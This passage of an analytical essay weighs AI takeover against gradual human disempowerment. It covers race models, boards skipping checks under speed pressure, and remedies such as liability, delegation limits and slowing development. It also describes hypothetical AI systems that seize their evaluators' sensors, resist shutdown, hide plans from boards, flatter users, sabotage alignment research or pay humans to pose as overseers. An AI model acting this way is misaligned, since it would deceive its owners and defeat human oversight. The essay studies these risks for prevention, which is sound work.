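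Ryan Greenblatt doubted this in a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He supposed that developers could align each system with its owner at little extra cost. People could then ask their systems whether a proposed change would leave their owners powerless, and reject it if so. This would not require an agreement with rivals, because shareholders, board members and officials have selfish reasons to keep their power. He did worry that some people would use AI to take power from everyone else, but he considered that a different danger with different remedies.

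One coauthor of the paper replied that competition operates on so many levels that races would still be hard to avoid, and that much depends on how difficult it is to coordinate. If it is very difficult, people might race even though they understand the danger. Another coauthor objected that institutions, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Even chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institution they are supposed to lead, and an AI system aligned with that institution might serve people much less well than it seems to.

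In a separate discussion, one of the authors compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests, but other people in the city pursue their own growth, and governments and companies keep taxing the forest or bidding for it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell. The author was not certain that this would happen with AI, and thought it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

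Good advice may also fail to reach the people who need it. One commenter pointed out that an AI system that respects its owner's wishes may withhold bad news if the owner doesn't want to hear it. Some agreements also work only if nearly everyone takes part. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, mostly agrees with Greenblatt. It suggests that, if researchers solve alignment, only dozens of people would need to keep control of the dominant countries and AI companies. Those people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and a strong interest in listening. It guesses that all people losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

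The notes also include an attempt at the most convincing version of the opposing case. In it, about 20 leading companies, spread across several rival blocs, sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down the danger. Customers prefer these systems to honest ones and adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the belief that AI systems deserve to use resources for their own purposes. A few people still want truthful AI, but their share of the economy keeps shrinking. No system in this story seeks power, but the systems are mildly misaligned because they mislead people about where events are heading.

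The structural failure that remains most plausible even if AI systems are perfectly aligned is one in which most people lose power and a few keep it. That could be a catastrophe for nearly everyone, but it is weaker support for the claim that obedient systems would leave nobody in charge.

### What speed does to these arguments

Christiano's question applies equally to fast and slow failures. An aligned company has no more reason to destroy its owners' oxygen over one year than over thirty. But speed affects how hard it is to keep a company aligned.

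Suppose a board wants to spend a full day checking the company after every 30 days of work, and the company waits during the check. At human speed, the company spends about 3 per cent of its time waiting. If AI does the work 50 times faster, the same work takes just over 14 hours, and the company spends about 63 per cent of its time waiting. The numbers are invented, but the example supports Critch's story. A board that would readily accept 3 per cent might be unable to accept 63 per cent. It could let another AI system do the checking, but then it would have to trust that system.

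Speed can also make it harder to spend time on the original alignment work. Greenblatt imagined a race between company A, which doesn't care whether people keep control, and company B, which does. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and the first to finish wins everything. B spends an extra month on alignment, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of aligning its AI. It therefore finishes first a third of the time, and does so with aligned AI a sixth of the time.

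If the two companies could never be more than a month apart and the alignment work still took a month, B would never win. If they could be up to a year apart, B would win with aligned AI about 23 per cent of the time. As with correction cycles, the result doesn't change if the alignment work speeds up as much as everything else. Greenblatt used the example to argue that misalignment is the real problem in such a race. But B has to hurry only because A is competing with it, so the example also supports Shah's view that both failures matter.

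People also disagree about how long the extra cost lasts. Greenblatt thinks a company might pay it once and then have AI systems that help keep their successors aligned. If companies have to keep paying, the careful ones fall further behind with each new generation of AI, and a fast takeoff could fit several generations into a year.

Speed counts against the structural story in other respects. One of its authors told Greenblatt that faster change would be a good objection to it. The story involves a sustained period in which AI has replaced human labour but there has been no breakthrough in alignment or cooperation. If superintelligence arrives after a few months, there may be no such period.

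The same author remarked that slow change makes it harder to tell a selfish grab for power from an effort to grow to avoid falling behind. Founding a company or a political party could be either. The remark was about people, but it counts against the idea that speed makes structural failure and takeover the same. An organisation that takes over the government in a week has almost certainly seized power, but one that comes to dominate a country over thirty years may never have planned to.

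Of these tests, the result of removing one company changes most when a structural failure takes only a few years, because the time a rival needs to catch up matters more in a short race. In that respect, a faster structural failure is more like a takeover. But unlike a takeover, it could still happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

### A fight over sensors

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) discusses two kinds of misaligned system that could fight people in much the same way. One comes from another of Christiano's stories, in which developers train AI systems to make the world look good to human judges. For example, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People improve the checks, which works for a while, but eventually the systems find it easier to control what the judges see than to improve the world.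 They then seize the sensors the judges rely on and fight anyone who tries to take them back.

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes the other kind of AI system. Its goals have little to do with what its training measured, and it fights people because they might switch it off. Clarke and Martin say that when these systems crush human opposition in general, it might be hard to distinguish them from systems fighting for control of their own sensors.

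The difference matters for prevention, even though somebody facing the machines would have little reason to care about it. Better measures of what people want might have prevented the fight over sensors, or at least delayed it. They would have done less to stop the other systems, which could also score well on a better measure while waiting for a chance to act.

Power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may use the same methods to get it. We should therefore expect many catastrophes to end alike even if their causes differ, which makes a similar ending weak evidence of a common cause.

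The well-defended factories of the Production Web may keep people out because an owner once ordered them to protect the property, or because the systems running them are trying to stay in control. Investigators would learn more from records made before the fight than from the fight itself. They might find minutes in which boards cancelled their checks to keep up with competitors, signs that the systems had hidden their plans from the boards, or both.

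### Remedies when there is little time

A remedy has to address a cause and take effect before the point of no return. The table's last column gives rough judgements for a failure that takes one to three years.

| Remedy | Against a takeover | Against a structural failure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | Helps directly | Helps where misalignment contributes | Existing methods may improve in time, but basic research may not |
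| Competition and liability rules | Help indirectly, by reducing haste | Help directly | Probably too slow unless the law already exists |
| Limits on delegation | Help by leaving AI with less power to use | Help directly | Feasible for a few critical uses |
| Slowing development | Helps by giving researchers time | Helps by giving institutions time | Quick for one company, uncertain for all |

Alignment work is the most direct protection against a takeover. Whether it would also prevent gradual disempowerment depends partly on what counts as alignment work. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, says that gradual disempowerment is perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem. He notes that AI systems aligned with one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem on their behalf. He also thinks that research on the treacherous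 turn still has too little funding, and that gradual disempowerment offers far fewer projects that people could start now.

Aligned AI might also help people cooperate. Kosoy thought people could leave much of the design of cooperative AI to systems already aligned with their owners. But Shulman expected the more important coordination problems to arise earlier, among the people developing the technology, so this help might come too late.

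AI could speed up alignment research too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines millions of superintelligent systems working on it at more than 100 times human speed, which would fit over 300 years of thinking into three years. But systems that are too misaligned would make little progress or might sabotage the work, so people would have to roughly align the first ones without this help.

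Competition and liability rules deal more directly with the structure. They can make a company pay for harm its systems do to others, or give it less reason to skip safety checks. The Knight Capital case shows that such a rule can work even when a failure takes only minutes, if the rule is already in place. But liability has to change companies' behaviour through smaller accidents, because nobody can collect damages after permanently losing control. Its effect against a takeover is indirect, since a company might test a system for longer if it expected to pay for the consequences of releasing it.

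Antitrust law could help or hinder. Breaking up a dominant company is slow and adds competitors. If Critch is right that antitrust law helps keep boards from agreeing to slow down, a regulator could instead permit agreements that deal only with safety. That would probably be quicker than a breakup, but companies might use the permission to fix prices.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose a progressive tax on AI revenue, with the proceeds going to people. Mowshowitz thinks this is worth trying but wonders how it would work if most people acted under the direction of AI, since companies could then disguise AI revenue as human income. Such a tax could keep people from losing all their economic power, but it would not stop an AI system that was about to seize control.

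Limits on delegation help against both kinds of failure, because people stay practiced at making decisions and a misaligned system has less power to misuse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of key decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz objects that such rules would be expensive and that countries without them would have an advantage. An AI system could pay a person to pose as the decision-maker. A genuine overseer might not understand the decision, and might lose the job for slowing things down.

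In Critch's flash war, a false alarm leads to everyone's death whether officials or machines decide to fire, so requiring human approval achieves little by itself. A useful limit would have to give officials time and permission to doubt the report.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the opposite concern, that keeping decisions from aligned AI could be a grave mistake because people are often selfish and incompetent. This may well be right once people have strong evidence that the AI is aligned. They probably wouldn't have that evidence in a takeoff of a few months, which would strengthen the case for at least temporary limits on what AI can decide. Limits on a few uses, such as launching weapons or switching off the systems that monitor the AI, would also be easier to enforce than limits across the whole economy.

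Slowing development gives people more time to use all the other remedies. In the earlier invented example, three more years would allow a second correction cycle and reduce the failure's chance of surviving from 80 to 64 per cent. The extra time would not by itself align any system or end the competition, and people could keep handing decisions to the AI they already had.

Mowshowitz expects it to be much harder to stop people from deploying advanced AI than to stop companies from developing it. Firms, governments and individuals everywhere deploy AI, and all of them have something to gain from it. If he is right, slowing development may be the more realistic way to prevent even a structural failure, although that failure happens through deployment. OpenAI's pause in 2026 showed that one company can stop within days, but not that several rivals would stop together. In Greenblatt's example,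 company B loses ground if it waits alone.

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn recommends "triage mode". On his short timelines, he thinks people no longer have time to make the risk very low, so they should reduce it wherever they can. He doubts that a project can finish both its basic research and its practical work in time unless it has a clear way to make a difference within a year. He doesn't want everyone to work like this, but thinks more people should as the evidence for short timelines grows. His rule would favour better monitoring, limits on a few critical uses and preparations for a joint pause. It would rule out most antitrust reform and much fundamental research.

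*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people could study a gradual process as it developed and use powerful AI to respond, whereas a takeover or a coup might be too far advanced by the time they recognised it. This is sensible advice for a process that takes decades, but in one that takes three years, people might spend the first year finding out that anything was wrong, and would then need laws that take longer than two years to pass. Much of that legislation would also fail Hobbhahn's one-year test, so governments would have to start on it earlier than either argument recommends.
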